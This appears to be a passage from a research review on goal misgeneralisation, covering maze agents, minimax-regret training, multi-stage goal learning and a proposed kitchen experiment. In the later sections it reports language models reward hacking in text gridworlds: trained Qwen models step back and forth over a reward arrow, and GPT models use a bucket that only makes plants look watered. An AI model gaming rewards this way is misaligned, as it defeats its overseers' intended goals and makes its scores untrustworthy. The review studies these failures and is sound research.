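| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
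|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the upper right corner |
| Find the line | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the line task, nothing in training favoured "line" over "yellow", so whether the agent made a mistake depends on what its designer intended. The mistake is clearer in the chest task, where the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. Each chest used up one key, so half the keys in the test were useless. Sometimes the agent even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. This behaviour resembles the detours for a useless key in *A Behavioural and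 Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, but here the researchers knew why the agent had learned to seek keys.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a misplaced goal from lost skill. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, and how probable under an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went efficiently to where the goal used to be, but only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a path and got stuck after starting somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

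### How often training must separate the goals

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such levels are much rarer. Let α be the share of training levels where pursuing the stand-in can give a poor result on the true goal, and suppose an agent's total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the stand-in perfectly loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible, or 0.001 if α is 0.001. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may stop at such an agent. The researchers prove that this can happen but don't show how likely it is.

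Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. This shortfall is called regret:

G(π; θ) = (best possible average reward in level θ) − (average reward of policy π in level θ).

In training that minimises the maximum regret, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary should choose levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers prove that an agent whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best possible reward after any change within the given set of levels. The proof assumes that the adversary always finds the levels with the highest regret, so it doesn't show how well real adversaries work.

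The researchers tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the stand-in goal was to reach the dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in levels that separated the goals. The share of levels that separated the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

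Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, needed about 10% separating levels to teach the right goal in the corner and chest worlds, but only about 1% in the dish world. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish world.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer levels that separated the goals. In the corner world, every version worked when 1% of training levels did so, and some worked with fewer. The best version replayed and edited high-regret levels, and used a separate program to solve each level and calculate the regret exactly. It worked well in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. However, calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result, which designers usually can't calculate for complicated tasks.

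A more practical version estimates the best possible result from the highest reward the agent has ever earned on that level. This failed in the chest world. Chests were rare in the levels that separated the goals, so the agent seldom earned a high reward there by chance. This made the estimated regret too low, and the adversary neglected the levels that mattered most. The editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate.

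When training included no separating levels, replaying old levels couldn't help. The editing method could still prevent misgeneralisation if its edits could create such levels. In the kitchen example, an editor that only moved furniture would never produce a stove that doesn't heat. The reward also has to be correct in the new levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume.

They also tested trained agents on 122 mazes that were identical except for the cheese's position. With better training, the agents reached the cheese in more positions. A misplaced goal can therefore be a matter of degree, and an agent that finds the cheese in one new position may still miss it in another.

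### Goals from an earlier stage of training

Developers usually train large AI systems in several stages, so an agent may have learned more than one goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that navigate 8 × 8 mazes. In each stage, an agent earned a reward for reaching one object, such as a red cross. They first trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, bringing the total to 108 agents.

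Next, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, giving it 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs. Some objects had a colour or shape the agents had never seen in training. An agent trained only on red crosses has never had to choose between red things and crosses, so the reward doesn't determine whether it will prefer a red ring or a black cross.

The agents' choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent, so that

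P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. This differs from the earlier line task, where the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. The preference may depend on the particular shapes, colours and networks, so neither result shows what agents in general will prefer.

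To explain the effects of a second stage, Brown and Young model an agent as if it had a value for each colour and shape, and valued an object at the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero, and training raises both features equally. These invented numbers show what happens when an agent trains on a red cross and then on a black one:

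| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross is already worth 2, so training only has to add 1 to each feature. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it, so the agent prefers a red ring to a black ring even though its latest training rewarded a black object. Reversing the order of the stages would reverse this preference.

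The real agents showed the same patterns. Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, and features that appeared in both stages became stronger and left less value for new ones. In the full model, agents can also learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably has a fairly small effect overall.

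Each agent was trained with only one random seed, and all of them used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, so the results are weak evidence about the values of language models. They do suggest that an experimenter who knows only the last stage of an agent's training may misread its behaviour in a new world.

### Language models with ambiguous examples

Shah and colleagues describe an early language-model case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They gave the model Gopher ten example conversations about evaluating an arithmetic expression. Every expression had two unknowns, so answering always required asking for their values first. When Gopher then received an expression with no unknowns, it asked the unnecessary question "What's 6?"

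The examples in the prompt fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something before answering". CoinRun had the same kind of ambiguity, but the researchers didn't train Gopher with rewards on this task, and it may have just continued the pattern in its prompt. Gopher's question is therefore better evidence that examples can be ambiguous than that the model had acquired a lasting goal of asking questions.

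### Language models whose reward misses the outcome

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with rewards in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. In some of these, unlike in CoinRun, the reward differs from the intended outcome, so an agent can score highly and still do the wrong thing. With goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues point out, the agent scores poorly on the original reward because it is pursuing something else.

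In Boat Race, the intended outcome is to complete laps of a track. The agent earns reward by entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by stepping on and off one arrow. In Tomato Watering, the agent should water plants, but it can use a bucket that makes them all look watered. The prompt showed the grid and available actions but didn't state the objective or explain the reward. The table gives scores for models that hadn't trained on these tasks. Each cell lists the score for the intended outcome, then the reward.

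| Model | Boat Race | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.0 / −19.0 | 3.6 / 10.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.7 / 9.4 | 3.4 / 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.1 / −19.9 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.4 / 24.1 | 3.8 / 7.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that models exploit faulty rewards even without training on the task. The two GPT models' tomato scores fit this conclusion, since their rewards were about three or four times their scores for the intended outcome. The Boat Race scores are weaker evidence, because no model's reward was higher than its score for the intended outcome, and the model that completed laps did best on both. GPT-5-mini ended one run by stepping back and forth over an arrow, even after noting that it was oscillating. But when the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its score for the intended outcome rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so it had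 failed largely because it didn't know the task.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the Boat Race reward. Before training, they scored near the bottom on both measures. Afterwards, models of every size stepped back and forth over an arrow. The two largest earned rewards of about 22 but scored close to zero for the intended outcome. Encouraging more varied output didn't help, and encouraging it more strongly made the text incoherent.

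Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried a full lap. The reward may have mattered just as much. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and still earned only 24.1, hardly more than 22. If the training episodes were about as long, the models would have had almost no reason to prefer laps even if they had tried them.

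In another task, Distributional Shift, the agent has to reach a goal by going around lava, and the layout of the lava can change. Here the reward matches the intended outcome. The untrained models' average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5, when about 40 was possible. In one run, GPT-5-mini wrongly reasoned that it was lined up with the safe gap and moved up toward lava. This looks like a capability failure, because the model was trying to avoid the lava but misjudged its position.

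Models of every size learned to do well on this task, in both the training and validation episodes. Unless the validation episodes put the lava in positions the models hadn't met during training, these results don't show that the models could adapt to a changed layout. Even with new lava positions, the results would be little evidence about misplaced goals, because moving the lava doesn't distinguish a model that aims for the goal from one that aims for a particular stand-in.

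### The missing experiment with language models

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers rewarded a language model in worlds where two goals always coincided, then changed the mechanics to separate them. Singh and colleagues came closest. They trained Qwen3-8B on command-line tasks where the usual approach always worked, and found that it still usually failed in changed environments. But they didn't design a specific stand-in goal or show that the trained model had the skills to carry out the adapted solutions, so the failures could come from a lack of skill, a habit or a misplaced goal.

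Researchers could use the kitchen to test directly whether ambiguous training causes the failure. They could train several copies of a language model to heat soup, with 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the training in kitchens where the stove doesn't heat but another appliance does. They would then test every copy in a kitchen where the stove and refrigerator have swapped functions, tell it about the swap, and confirm that it can heat soup in the refrigerator when told exactly how. If the copies trained with fewer non-heating stoves used the stove more often in this test, that would be good evidence that the ambiguous training had caused the failure. The training might still have taught them a habit rather than a misplaced goal, and the test with a blocked stove and a working microwave could help tell the two apart.

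The researchers would also have to decide whether to state the goal in the prompt. The CoinRun agents had no written goal, but a language model can read "make the soup hot", which might be enough to stop it from learning the stand-in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite earlier work that gave agents written task descriptions for a similar purpose. The researchers could measure how much the instruction helps by training some copies of the model with it and others with only a description of the kitchen. They should also test the model before this training, because it has already read many recipes that tell people to heat soup on the stove.
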